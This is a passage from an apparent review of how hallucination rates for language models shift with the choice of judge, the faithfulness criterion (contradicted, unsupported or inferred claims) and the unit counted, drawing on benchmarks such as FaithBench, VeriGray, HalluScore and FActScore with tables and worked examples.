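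GPT-5 mini, using the faithfulness prompt, wrongly rejected 73 of the full answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Forty-five answers went from rejected to accepted when shortened, and four went from accepted to rejected. One question asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". The judge rejected an answer that named Melbourne and added that it is the capital of Victoria, but accepted the shortened version. Other deleted material was not really factual detail. When asked about owning a gun, one model first said it was an AI with no possessions, then discussed gun ownership in general.

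Added material therefore accounts for more than half of these false positives. The judge still rejected almost a quarter of the shortened answers, even though two people had found nothing wrong with the originals. The check on the shortened answers covered only whether the core answer had survived, so some may still have contained unsupported details.

The result also suggests that a faithfulness judge with short references partly measures the length of a model's answers. A company could lower its model's reported hallucination rate by training it to answer in two or three words, without making it more accurate.

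### Word overlap and entailment

Many researchers label answers without a model judge. The usual tool is ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that was designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference, not necessarily side by side. In its common form, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2 × (words in the shared sequence) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

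Answers that score below a chosen cut-off count as hallucinated. The answer about Melbourne has 19 words and shares one with the reference, so its score is 2 / 20 = 0.10. According to Valjakka and colleagues, several papers on hallucination detection use cut-offs of 0.3 or 0.5. With a one-word reference and a cut-off of 0.3, every answer longer than five words counts as hallucinated, whether it is right or wrong. Conversely, "Old dogs cannot learn new tricks" scores 0.83 against "Old dogs can learn new tricks", although it means the opposite.

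A cut-off has to fit the length of the answers. Valjakka and colleagues tuned a separate cut-off for each answering model on two thirds of the answers and applied it to the rest. For ROUGE-L, these cut-offs ranged from 0.03 to 0.10. At 0.03, a 60-word answer passes if it contains the one-word reference answer, even if its other details are false.

They also tested BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words so that synonyms can match, and an entailment classifier. They ran the classifier with the standard cut-off of 0.5, then with 0.01, the value that worked best in hindsight.

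| Method | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main annotator** | **44.7%** | **38.0%** | **51.0%** |
| ROUGE-L | 30.3% | 31.3% | 28.0% |
| BERTScore | 44.3% | 49.7% | 47.3% |
| Entailment, cut-off 0.5 | 96.0% | 95.3% | 96.3% |
| Entailment, cut-off 0.01 | 54.7% | 58.0% | 43.3% |

With the standard cut-off, the entailment classifier accepted only 37 of the 900 answers. It ranked the models in the same order as the human judges did, but only three answers in 300 separated the best model from the worst. ROUGE-L and the adjusted classifier both ranked Mistral first. BERTScore mislabelled 101 of Llama's 300 answers, but its rate for Llama was almost exactly right because its 50 false positives offset nearly all of its 51 false negatives.

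Poor labels also affect research on methods that predict hallucinations, for instance from a model's uncertainty about its own words. Researchers often measure these methods by AUROC, the probability that a hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than an acceptable one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A method that exactly reproduced the annotator's labels for Llama's 300 answers would have a true AUROC of 1. The error counts in the experiment imply that its measured AUROC would be only 0.70 with labels from ROUGE-L, 0.69 with labels from the standard entailment classifier and 0.88 with labels from GPT-5 mini and the factual-correctness prompt. A worse method could therefore score higher than a better one if its errors happened to match those in the labels.

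Word-overlap labels can favour methods in this way because the score falls as answers get longer, so a method that simply treats long answers as risky would agree with many of the labels. Valjakka and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that automatic metrics that match human judgements poorly can overstate progress or rank methods wrongly.

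Longer responses can also actually be more likely to contain hallucinations. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked unsupported passages in models' responses. The share of Llama-2-13B's responses with a hallucination rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest. Length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 uncertainty measures tested. Among responses of similar length, length did little better than guessing. Researchers can test a detection method on responses of similar length to check whether it detects anything besides length.

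### Weaknesses in the human labels

Valjakka and colleagues calculated their rates and error counts by treating the main annotator's labels as correct. A second annotator checked a third of the answers and agreed with the main annotator on 90.3% of them overall, but on only 85.9% of the answers to TruthfulQA questions. The two did not resolve their disagreements. Both could search the web, but nobody recorded how often they did, so it is unclear how many labels were based on the reference alone.

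Another weakness is that 258 of the 900 answers, most of them to TruthfulQA questions, were cut off when the models reached a length limit. GPT-5 mini with the factual-correctness prompt had a kappa of 0.80 with the main annotator on complete answers and 0.53 on cut-off ones. The second annotator's kappa fell less, from 0.83 to 0.75.

Length seems to be the main reason, because agreement also fell among complete answers as they got longer. Longer answers contain more claims to disagree about. The three best judges disagreed with the main annotator 4–5% of the time on answers of at most 32 tokens (the word fragments that models process). They disagreed 18–19% of the time on complete answers of at least 96 tokens, and 20–23% of the time on the cut-off ones.

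These errors are too small to explain the largest effects. Even if the annotator had mislabelled one answer in ten, the true rate for Mistral's answers could not be close to either 13% or 99%. The ranking of the three models is less certain. Neighbouring models differ by 6 or 7 points, and the margin of error on such a difference is about 8 points if the 300 answers from each model are treated as independent samples. The gap between Gemma and Mistral, at the two ends of the ranking, is larger than that margin.

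The experiment covers only English questions with short references, and the answering models are small and old. Longer references would support more of the details in a good answer, so the gap between the two criteria would probably be smaller. Valjakka and colleagues present the answers as a test set for judges, not as an estimate of how often models hallucinate.

### Five judges on a dental hygiene coach

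Newer judges also disagree, even when they all receive a detailed definition. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026) tested models that coach dental hygiene students by commenting on how a student plans to handle a patient. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on scenarios written by Claude Sonnet 5, and collected the models' responses to 200 new scenarios.

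Five judges received the same instructions, which defined a hallucination as a claim presented as fact that was invented, was unsupported by the scenario, or added a detail about the patient that the scenario had not given. General clinical knowledge and reasonable recommendations did not count as hallucinations merely because they were missing from the scenario. Each judge gave each response a single yes-or-no label.

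| Judge | Qwen3-8B's responses flagged | Granite-4.1-8B's responses flagged | Flags shared with at least one other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 4.5% | 3.5% | 81% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.0% | 11.5% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.0% | 15.5% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.0% | 17.0% | 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.0% | 21.5% | 68% |

For Qwen3-8B's responses, the highest hallucination rate is almost nine times the lowest. No dental expert has labelled these responses, so nobody knows which judge is most accurate, but the highest and lowest rates cannot both be nearly right. If GPT-6.1 Sol's 78 flags are all correct, Granite-4.2-30B missed at least 69 of those 78 responses. If Granite-4.2-30B is correct, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged at least 69 of the 191 acceptable responses.

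Across both models, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 responses that no other judge did, 29 of them from Qwen3-8B. Without those, its rates would be 24.5% and 16.5%, much closer to those of the middle three judges. Granite-4.2-30B passed 79 of the 400 responses that at least two other judges had flagged. These counts are not enough to tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol is too strict or Granite-4.2-30B too lenient, because a judge that finds real errors the others miss would also have many unshared flags, and judges can share the same mistake. DeShong and colleagues leave the question open until experts review the responses.

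Granite-4.1-8B had the lower hallucination rate under all five judges, but the size of the difference depended on the judge. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference was 17.5 points, with a 95% interval from 9.0 to 26.5. With the other four judges, it was between 1.0 and 3.5 points, and every interval included zero. A developer using a single judge would therefore find a reliable difference only with GPT-6.1 Sol.

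DeShong and colleagues also tested versions of the two models trained on fewer scenarios. With 1,000 training examples, all five judges flagged Qwen3-8B less often than Granite-4.1-8B, and with 2,000 they all flagged Granite-4.1-8B less often. The judges therefore agreed on the order at every training size, although some differences were only a single response. But how strict the judges were relative to each other changed with training size. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 43.0% of Granite-4.1-8B's responses with 1,000 examples and 12.0% with 2,000, where Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B both flagged more. A constant adjustment for GPT-6.1 Sol's strictness would therefore not make its rates match theirs.

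The judges disagreed partly over how to classify broken output. Thirty-five of Qwen3-8B's responses at the two larger sizes ran to the length limit, and nearly all of them ended in repeated, unrelated or fabricated text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 51% of these 35 as hallucinated, compared with 18% of the other responses from the same models. Qwen3.8-27B flagged 23% of the 35 and 20% of the others. It gave the 35 much lower relevance scores, so it apparently detected the problem but did not class it as hallucination.

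### When a different judge changes little

Changing the judge has a much smaller effect under some prompts. In Valjakka and colleagues' experiment, replacing one commercial judge with another could change the hallucination rate by 33 to 45 points under the faithfulness prompt, depending on the answering model. Under the factual-correctness prompt, the largest change was 3 points for Gemma's answers, 4 for Llama's and 12 for Mistral's. Much of the apparent difference between judges came from how they interpreted an instruction, and it nearly disappeared once the prompt specified how to treat true additions.

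A clear definition was not enough in the dental study, where the prompt listed many kinds of hallucination and several exceptions. The task was also harder than in the other experiment, where commercial judges had a reference answer and at most 128 tokens to check. The dental responses had a median of 512 tokens in the training data, and the hallucination prompt did not include a reference answer. Judges also had to decide which unsupported assumptions about a patient were "meaningful".

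The study by Agnimo and colleagues also suggests that judges disagree more on longer responses. They tested how well 46 uncertainty measures predict hallucinations in three older models, using three tasks from Bang and colleagues' HalluLens benchmark. The original judge was Llama-3.1-70B, and they repeated the labelling with a Qwen model. The two judges agreed strongly on the tasks that need only a simple verdict, where they decided whether a short answer matched the reference or whether the model declined to answer a question about something that does not exist. They differed on LongWiki, where a judge checks each claim in a long response against Wikipedia passages. Qwen marked fewer of those responses as hallucinated.

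The comparison of uncertainty measures nevertheless came out the same on all three tasks. On LongWiki, this was because the two judges ranked the responses similarly by quality, even though one was more generous. The LongWiki score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, measured against a target of 32. Agnimo and colleagues count a response as an error if the score is below 0.5. Suppose two responses contain 40 claims each:

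| | Strict judge: supported claims | Score | Lenient judge: supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 24 | 0.67 | 30 | 0.83 |
| Response B | 14 | 0.39 | 20 | 0.56 |

In this invented example, the hallucination rate is 50% under the strict judge and 0% under the lenient one, but both judges rank A above B. An uncertainty measure that gives B the higher risk would do well under either judge, as long as the comparison uses the order of the scores. Agnimo and colleagues' finding therefore supports using a different judge to compare detection methods, but the hallucination rate can still change with the judge, as it did on LongWiki.

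Results also depend on what the judge is asked to decide. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning errors in two small Qwen3 models, using a much larger Qwen3 model as the judge. The judge first decided whether each final answer was correct. If not, it located the step that went wrong and classified the error as a conflict with the context or a false statement of fact. It then rewrote each false statement as a separate question for the small model. A correct reply meant that the model knew the fact but had got it wrong while reasoning, and nearly 70% of the hallucinations were of this type. Two judges could agree on almost every final answer and still produce different breakdowns of the errors, because several steps may look wrong and the judge has to choose one.

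## Moving the line between contradicted, unsupported and inferred claims

The same labels can produce different hallucination rates. Annotators often sort doubtful claims into several categories, such as contradicted, unsupported but true, and debatable, and the rate depends on which of these categories count as hallucinations.

### Three rates from one set of labels

The effect is easy to see in a benchmark by Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, read summaries by ten models and marked every passage that was or might be a hallucination. They gave each passage one of three labels:

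- Unwanted: a clear hallucination that the article contradicts, or that is neither supported by the article, inferable from it nor true.
- Benign: a clear hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- Questionable: a passage that some people would call a hallucination and others would not.

A summary with no marked passages counts as consistent. Any other summary takes the worst label among its marked passages. From worst to mildest, the labels are unwanted, questionable and benign. Bao and colleagues calculated three hallucination rates for each model. The first includes only unwanted summaries, the second adds questionable ones, and the third also adds benign ones. Ranks are in brackets.

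| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1) | 52.5% (1) | 65.6% (2=) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% (2) | 54.1% (2) | 62.3% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.5% (3) | 55.7% (3) | 67.2% (4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4) | 62.3% (5) | 83.6% (7=) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% (5) | 59.0% (4) | 65.6% (2=) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% (6) | 70.5% (6) | 80.3% (6) |
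| Phi-3-mini | 63.9% (7) | 73.8% (7) | 78.7% (5) |
| Mistral-7B | 68.9% (8) | 78.7% (9) | 85.2% (9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% (9) | 75.4% (8) | 83.6% (7=) |
| Command-R | 73.8% (10) | 83.6% (10) | 93.4% (10) |

The average rate across the ten models rises from 56% to 67% and then to 77%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rises the most, by 34 points, and the model drops from fourth place to joint seventh, largely because 21.3% of its summaries contain nothing worse than a benign addition. Its rate is 3 points lower than Gemini 1.5 Flash's if only unwanted summaries count, but 18 points higher if all three labels count. Gemini added acceptable background much less often, so the last column partly measures how much a model elaborates.

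GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo also swap places, but the differences are too small to mean much. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that each model had 61 scored summaries, although the benchmark has 66 articles. If so, GPT-4o is ahead by three summaries in the first column and behind by two in the last.

A fourth count could include unwanted and benign summaries but leave out questionable ones, because under the faithfulness criterion benign passages are definite hallucinations and questionable passages are not. The published figures give only a minimum for this rate, because a summary with both a questionable and a benign passage is classified as questionable. The minimum is 52.5% for both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and 70.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

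These rates do not measure how often the models, which date from 2024, hallucinated on ordinary articles. Bao and colleagues started with summaries from Vectara's leaderboard and kept articles for which five automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. The sample therefore has few obvious hallucinations or obviously clean summaries. Borderline cases are probably overrepresented, so moving the line would have a smaller effect on a random sample.

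The annotators agreed less when borderline labels were included. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for consistent and unwanted summaries. It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries were counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable became a third category. Part of the last drop is expected, since three categories give people more ways to disagree than two. Agreement in the first round, when annotators worked alone, was sometimes as low as zero. They then discussed their differences and could keep their original label if they were confident in it. FaithJudge, a later model judge, reuses these labels.

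### VeriGray's formal definitions

The labels "benign" and "questionable" leave a lot to the annotator's judgment. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, relabelled several *FaithBench* sentences and found problems in both directions. One summary mentioned the "2014 Man Booker Prize" when the article said only that the prize was in its 46th year. All the annotators had called this consistent, although a reader needs outside knowledge to work out the year. Another summary said the golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one, but the record was for the five holes-in-one that several players scored that day. One of the four annotators had called this error benign and two had called it questionable.

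Ding and colleagues replaced these labels with logical conditions in their own benchmark, VeriGray. Let *D* be the document, *s* a sentence in the summary and *E* the world knowledge outside the document. ⊨ again means "entails". *E* excludes knowledge of the language itself, such as what words mean, because nobody could read the document without it.

| Label | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
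| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but without such an equivalent for everything | 13% |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | about 3% |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s | 12% |
| Out-dependent | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s | 9% |
| Ambiguous | different readings of the text lead to different labels | under 1% |

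Annotators label each sentence using a decision tree. They first check whether the sentence states a fact, and set aside remarks such as "would you like to learn more?" For a factual sentence, they check whether the document supports it explicitly, by implication or not at all. If the document doesn't support it, they check for a contradiction, and then search the web to see whether the document and outside knowledge together support the sentence. An out-dependent label requires a link to a reliable page. If a sentence has more than one reading, annotators go through the tree for each, and the sentence is ambiguous if the results differ.

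In the main example, the document reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus put on his first green jacket in 1963 and his sixth in 1986. The summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. This is correct, but the document doesn't explain that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Only a reader who already knows this would consider the summary sentence supported. Ding and colleagues label it out-dependent.

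VeriGray contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries written by models in *FaithBench* and by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were contradicting or fabricated, and about 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. GPT-5's hallucination rate is therefore about 6% if the uncertain sentences count as acceptable and about 22% if they count as hallucinated. Excluding them, as Ding and colleagues do in one of their tests of detectors, would give 6 out of 84, or about 7%.

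The same choice raises the rate for all models together from about 15% to about 25%, an increase of about two thirds, while GPT-5's rate more than triples. GPT-5's rate changes more because it makes few clear errors, so uncertain sentences make up a larger share of those that could count against it. Qwen3-8B, with 32% clearly unfaithful sentences, has a higher rate than GPT-5 whether or not uncertain sentences count as unfaithful.

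The formal definitions leave two difficulties. One is that the out-dependent label covers both claims that interpret the document and claims that have nothing to do with it. In the earlier Marie Curie example, the claim that she grew up in Warsaw would be out-dependent because outside knowledge alone supports it, whereas the green-jacket sentence restates something the document reports. A benchmark could not use this label alone to accept inferred claims and reject true additions.

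The other difficulty is separating knowledge of language from knowledge of the world. Whether "two different sciences" follows from "physics" and "chemistry" depends on whether the difference between them is part of what the words mean. Ding and colleagues also needed extra rules for particular kinds of text. A summary may repeat a quotation from a named source as fact, but if the source is anonymous, the summary must keep the uncertainty.

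Even with the out-dependent label defined in the prompt, language models missed most of the sentences that should have received it. They usually labelled them faithful, perhaps because they used their own knowledge to judge them. A model judge may therefore be more lenient than its instructions specify. It can also be stricter, as GPT-5.4 may have been when it rejected nearly every answer under the faithfulness prompt of Valjakka and colleagues.

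### The generic hearer

Many faithfulness guidelines draw on the Attributable to Identified Sources framework, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. It tests a statement against a source *P* by putting "According to *P*" in front of the statement. The statement is attributable if a "generic hearer" would agree with the resulting sentence "with a chosen level of confidence". If the statement depends on earlier conversation, annotators first work out its full meaning, so "He was 25 years old" might become "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

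The framework permits some inference. A source that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the statement about his age, although the reader has to do the subtraction. In a harder example, the source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three *Lord of the Rings* films, and the statement is that the full trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions.

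Real annotators differ from the generic hearer, and Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that cultural background and expertise will affect their judgements. They list the trilogy among the cases where this could happen. To limit the effect, they trained nine full-time annotators, collected five judgements for each output and used the majority. They told annotators to apply the test strictly and to make no assumptions beyond what the text conveys. They also hid the source until annotators had decided whether the output was understandable, because people who can see the source tend to forgive vague wording.

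The definition sets no specific level of confidence, so two teams can follow it and still classify the same claim differently. According to Ding and colleagues, annotation guidelines often don't specify how much common sense or outside knowledge an annotator may use.

### Ambiguous items in existing benchmarks

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked human labels from 14 public datasets. Each item pairs a document with a statement and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. Four models checked 1,749 items. When a model's answer differed from the human label and three other model judges rated its reasoning as sound, two people reviewed the item. Of the 344 items they reviewed, 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous and 68 were mistakes by the model. The ambiguous items make up 9.1% of the 1,749 items.

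Missing context caused 37.7% of the ambiguities, for example when a document gives only part of a person's name and the statement gives all of it. Wording with several possible meanings caused 29.6%. Another 20.1% depended on knowledge that the annotator might lack. In one football story, the statement used "Red Devils" where the document had "United". A model accepted it as a nickname for Manchester United, but an annotator who did not know the nickname could reasonably reject it. Another 10.1% involved numerical precision, such as whether "1000" is acceptable for "1000.3".

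These items affected comparisons between detectors. MiniCheck, a small model trained to check facts, fell from second to fifth of nine after Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items. Two of the strongest models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with each other on 85.3% of the clear items and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

Most models scored very badly against the original labels of the ambiguous items. Seo and colleagues suspect the datasets follow different conventions for such cases. The selection method probably contributed too, because an item entered the ambiguous set only if at least one strong model had disagreed with its label.

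The corrections also made the labels more lenient overall. The original sample was half supported and half unsupported by design, but only 44% of the statements in the cleaned set are unsupported. In one group of news summaries, the unsupported share fell from 50% to 25%. The procedure may explain some of this change, because reviewers saw a model's argument against the original label when they judged each item.

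The 9.1% is not an estimate for the full datasets. Seo and colleagues had already filtered out roughly 45% of the examples, most of them because a language model judged the statements unverifiable or ambiguous. They also did not check the items on which the models and the human labels agreed.

### Inferences from a conversation

Besides adding outside knowledge, a model can go beyond a source by drawing a plausible conclusion from hints in it. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) compares GPT-4's and Alpaca-13B's summaries of everyday conversations with those of BART, an older and smaller system. In one conversation, Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is probably right, though neither Greg nor Betsy says so.

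Ferracane and colleagues call this a circumstantial inference. Such inferences made up about 38% of the errors in the two language models' summaries and 1% of those in BART's. Counting them as errors therefore makes the improvement from BART to GPT-4 look smaller than it would if they were accepted.

They argue that these inferences can be reasonable in casual conversation, where speakers leave out what both already know. Such inferences are more dangerous in a summary of a medical appointment. If a doctor and patient discuss blood sugar, a model might infer that the patient has diabetes, and the summary could record a diagnosis that nobody made.

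### Claims that a medical record does not state

Medical benchmarks do not always count unsupported claims as hallucinations. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, tested whether several copies of a model make fewer errors when they work on a case together. A model judge checked each claim in the explanations that accompanied their answers. For questions about a patient's hospital notes, it labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or not in the notes, but only contradicted claims counted towards the hallucination rate. If a model invented a history of heart failure and the notes contained nothing about the patient's heart, the invention would not count.

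On medical exam questions, Jang and colleagues used a stricter rule. The judge first checked each claim against the case and a human-written explanation of the right answer. If that didn't settle the claim, the judge checked it against passages from medical textbooks and reference works. They counted contradicted claims as hallucinations, along with "fabrications", their term for claims that none of this material could confirm or refute. Working alone, GPT-5.4-mini had 4.2% contradicted claims and 11.0% fabrications, for a total of 15.3% after rounding. Under the rule for hospital notes, its rate would have been 4.2%.

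Which claims count as hallucinations can decide whether a method appears to work. When three copies of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash answered as a panel of specialists, with a fourth combining their answers, contradicted claims fell from 5.6% to 4.9% and fabrications rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. The panel reduces hallucination if only contradictions count, but increases it if fabrications count too. The 0.7-point fall in contradictions may be noise.

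There is good reason to treat the fabrication rate differently from the contradiction rate. A claim counts as a fabrication if the reference material doesn't cover it, so a larger library lowers the fabrication rate. In a pilot with 336 unresolved claims, 68% could be settled using the collection that Jang and colleagues assembled, compared with 42% using the passages supplied with the exam questions. They therefore describe the fabrication rate as an upper bound and less reliable than the contradiction rate.

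Their annotation instructions, however, told annotators not to fill gaps from outside knowledge, so a statement could be "perfectly correct medicine" and still be "not stated". A claim about absence, such as "The note does not mention hypertension", counted as supported if the note really did not mention it, even though there was no sentence to point to. Even with these rules, two of the authors who sorted 100 claims about patient records into the three categories agreed on only 64%, with a kappa of 0.435.

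### Hedged and partly wrong answers

How certain an answer sounds can also affect whether it counts as a hallucination. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. Part of its data comes from an earlier benchmark, *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), which defines a hallucination as an unsupported claim that the model presents as fact. If a model gives a wrong answer but expresses uncertainty, annotators record an error, not a hallucination. However, an answer that relies on hedges such as "many people believe" still counts as a hallucination.

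The rule has a sensible purpose, since a reader who sees "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1945" has more reason to check the date than one who sees a confident "1945". But it also lets a model lower its hallucination rate without getting more answers right. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions wrongly and hedges 12 of the wrong answers. Its hallucination rate is 18% under this rule and 30% if every wrong answer counts. Adding a hedge to every answer would bring the rate under this rule close to zero and make the model less useful.

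Alansari and Luqman also accept an answer that gets the main point right but adds a false detail. Annotators mark the false passage separately, but the answer keeps the label "no hallucination". GPT-5 had the lowest factual hallucination rate of the 17 models they tested, 25.15%, which excludes both hedged mistakes and false details in otherwise correct answers. These false details were fairly rare, probably because the prompt asked for brief answers, and tended to be more common in models that wrote longer answers.

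The rest of the competition's data comes from *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) and follows the opposite rule. *HalluTruthQA-4K* labels a whole answer as hallucinated if any part of it is false, including a date, quotation or citation that supports a correct conclusion. By this rule, 44.7% of the 4,000 answers contain a hallucination. The rate is highest, at 49.7%, for questions about Islam, where an answer can be right and still cite the wrong verse.

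Two subtasks of the competition combine both datasets under a single yes-or-no label. A correct answer with a wrong date is labeled acceptable in one dataset and hallucinated in the other, so a detector cannot follow both rules unless it can distinguish which dataset an answer came from. The agreement statistics don't show this conflict because each group of annotators applied its own rule consistently. Alansari and colleagues report kappas of 0.94 to 0.98 for the first dataset and 0.92 for the second.

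An answer can also imply a false claim. One question in the competition was when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model replied "In the year 1945". The year is right, but Qabbani graduated from the University of Damascus, so the reply leaves the false premise uncorrected. The annotators labelled it hallucinated, although a judge that compared only the year with the reference would have passed it.

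### The case for a strict line

The main argument for counting every claim that goes beyond the source is that other people can check the result. Rashkin and colleagues want systems to provide evidence for their statements so that users and developers can see how far the source supports each one. An auditor who compares a summary with a contract or a patient's notes can point to the supporting sentence or report that there is none. The auditor doesn't have to know whether an added claim is true, and for a claim about a patient, there may be no other source to check.

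A strict test can also save people work. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how well the document supported each sentence, using saved web pages as an aid. By accepting only the sentences it rated as best supported, they could cover more than 60% of the total with an error rate below 4%, so people could concentrate on the rest.

But even a strict reader has to infer something. Resolving a pronoun or subtracting one date from another goes beyond the literal text, so strict guidelines still have to set a limit on inference, and the trilogy example shows that careful people can set it differently. A strict rate also counts a helpful explanation the same as an invented diagnosis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-7B both have a rate of 83.6% in the last column of the *FaithBench* table, but unwanted hallucinations make up 49.2 points of Claude's rate and 70.5 points of Qwen's.

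### The case for a lenient line

One argument for accepting true additions is that users often value the reasoning and background knowledge a model contributes, as Bao and colleagues note. A reader who does not follow golf learns more from "won the Masters six times" than from "collected six green jackets". If a benchmark penalises the first version, developers have a reason to train models to copy phrases that readers may not understand.

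This argument is convincing for general readers, but someone has to check that the additions are true. That takes longer than comparing two texts, and the answer may depend on which references are available, as it did for the exam questions. The argument also assumes that people agree on what readers would welcome, and the *FaithBench* annotators agreed least when separating the borderline cases.

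A lenient rule must also cover cases where the source itself is wrong. Bao and colleagues still count a true statement as a hallucination if it contradicts the article. The definitions in VeriGray avoid the problem by assuming the document and outside knowledge never conflict.

In high-stakes work, details that a model adds can do harm even if they are usually right. A doctor who reads "history of diabetes" in a summary will probably assume the diagnosis came from the patient's record. If the model inferred it from a conversation about blood sugar, the doctor can't tell from the sentence alone.

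## What the percentage is a percentage of

Even when the judge and the criterion stay the same, a hallucination rate depends on its denominator. GPT-5's rate of about 6% in VeriGray, for example, is a percentage of sentences. The percentage of its summaries with at least one clearly unfaithful sentence could be several times higher.

### From sentences to whole answers

If each sentence has a probability *p* of being unfaithful, independently of the others, the probability that an answer of *n* sentences contains at least one unfaithful sentence is

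1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

VeriGray's summaries average about five sentences. With p = 0.06 and n = 5, the formula gives 27%, so the same labels could yield a headline rate of 6% of sentences or about 27% of summaries.

| Sentences in the answer | 1% of sentences unfaithful | 6% of sentences unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 5 | 5% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 46% |
| 20 | 18% | 71% |

Independence is a doubtful assumption. Some articles are harder to summarise than others, and a model that confuses two people in its first sentence may repeat the confusion in the next four. Both effects concentrate errors in fewer summaries. Suppose 1% of sentences are unfaithful in four fifths of the summaries and 26% in the rest. The overall sentence rate is still 6%, but only about 19% of five-sentence summaries contain an error. If every summary has exactly five sentences, a 6% sentence rate allows a summary rate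 anywhere from 6% to 30%. The rate is 6% if the bad summaries are wrong in every sentence, and 30% if no summary has more than one unfaithful sentence. The 27% estimate, which assumes independence, is close to the upper limit.

Longer answers score worse when a benchmark counts the answers that contain a false claim, because each extra claim is another chance for an error. Suppose one model makes 5 claims per answer, 2% of them false, and another makes 20 claims per answer, 1% of them false. If errors are independent, about 10% of the first model's answers and 18% of the second's contain a false claim. The second model's error rate is nearly twice as high per answer, even though it is half as high per claim. For only 5% of its answers to contain a false claim, the second model could get only about one claim in 390 wrong.

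The more useful rate depends on how people use the answers. A lawyer who has to withdraw a brief over one invented case needs the rate per document. The rate per claim is better for comparing models that write at different lengths, but a model can lower it by padding its answers. If one claim in ten is false, the rate is 10%, and adding ten obvious truths would reduce it to 5% without removing the error.

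An average over answers can also differ from an average over claims. If one answer has two false claims out of four and another has one out of sixteen, the average of the two answers' rates is 28%, but only 15% of the claims are false. Some human-labelled datasets average over sentences, which makes their rates hard to compare with rates for whole answers.

Benchmarks that check claims separately but label the whole answer need a rule for combining the results. *CREDENCE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting compound claims, describes two such rules. In one passage, the whole claim gets the label most of its parts have. In another, it fails if the evidence refutes any part, stays undecided if any part lacks sufficient evidence, and passes only if every part has support. If compound claims have three independent parts, each with a 6% chance of being false, the strict rule would reject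 17% of them and the majority rule 1%.

The strict rule better fits the paper's own argument for splitting claims. A model that checks a compound claim in one pass may accept it because the evidence strongly supports two of its three parts but contradicts the third. A majority vote over the parts would also accept that claim.

### How claim-splitting methods work

Sentences are an awkward unit because one sentence can contain several facts, some true and some false. FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023 to evaluate biographies, uses a language model to split each sentence into short claims that each contain one piece of information. For each claim, the software retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a language model checks whether they support it. A biography's score is the share of its claims that are supported. A model's score is the average over its biographies,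 leaving out the people it declined to write about. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58%.

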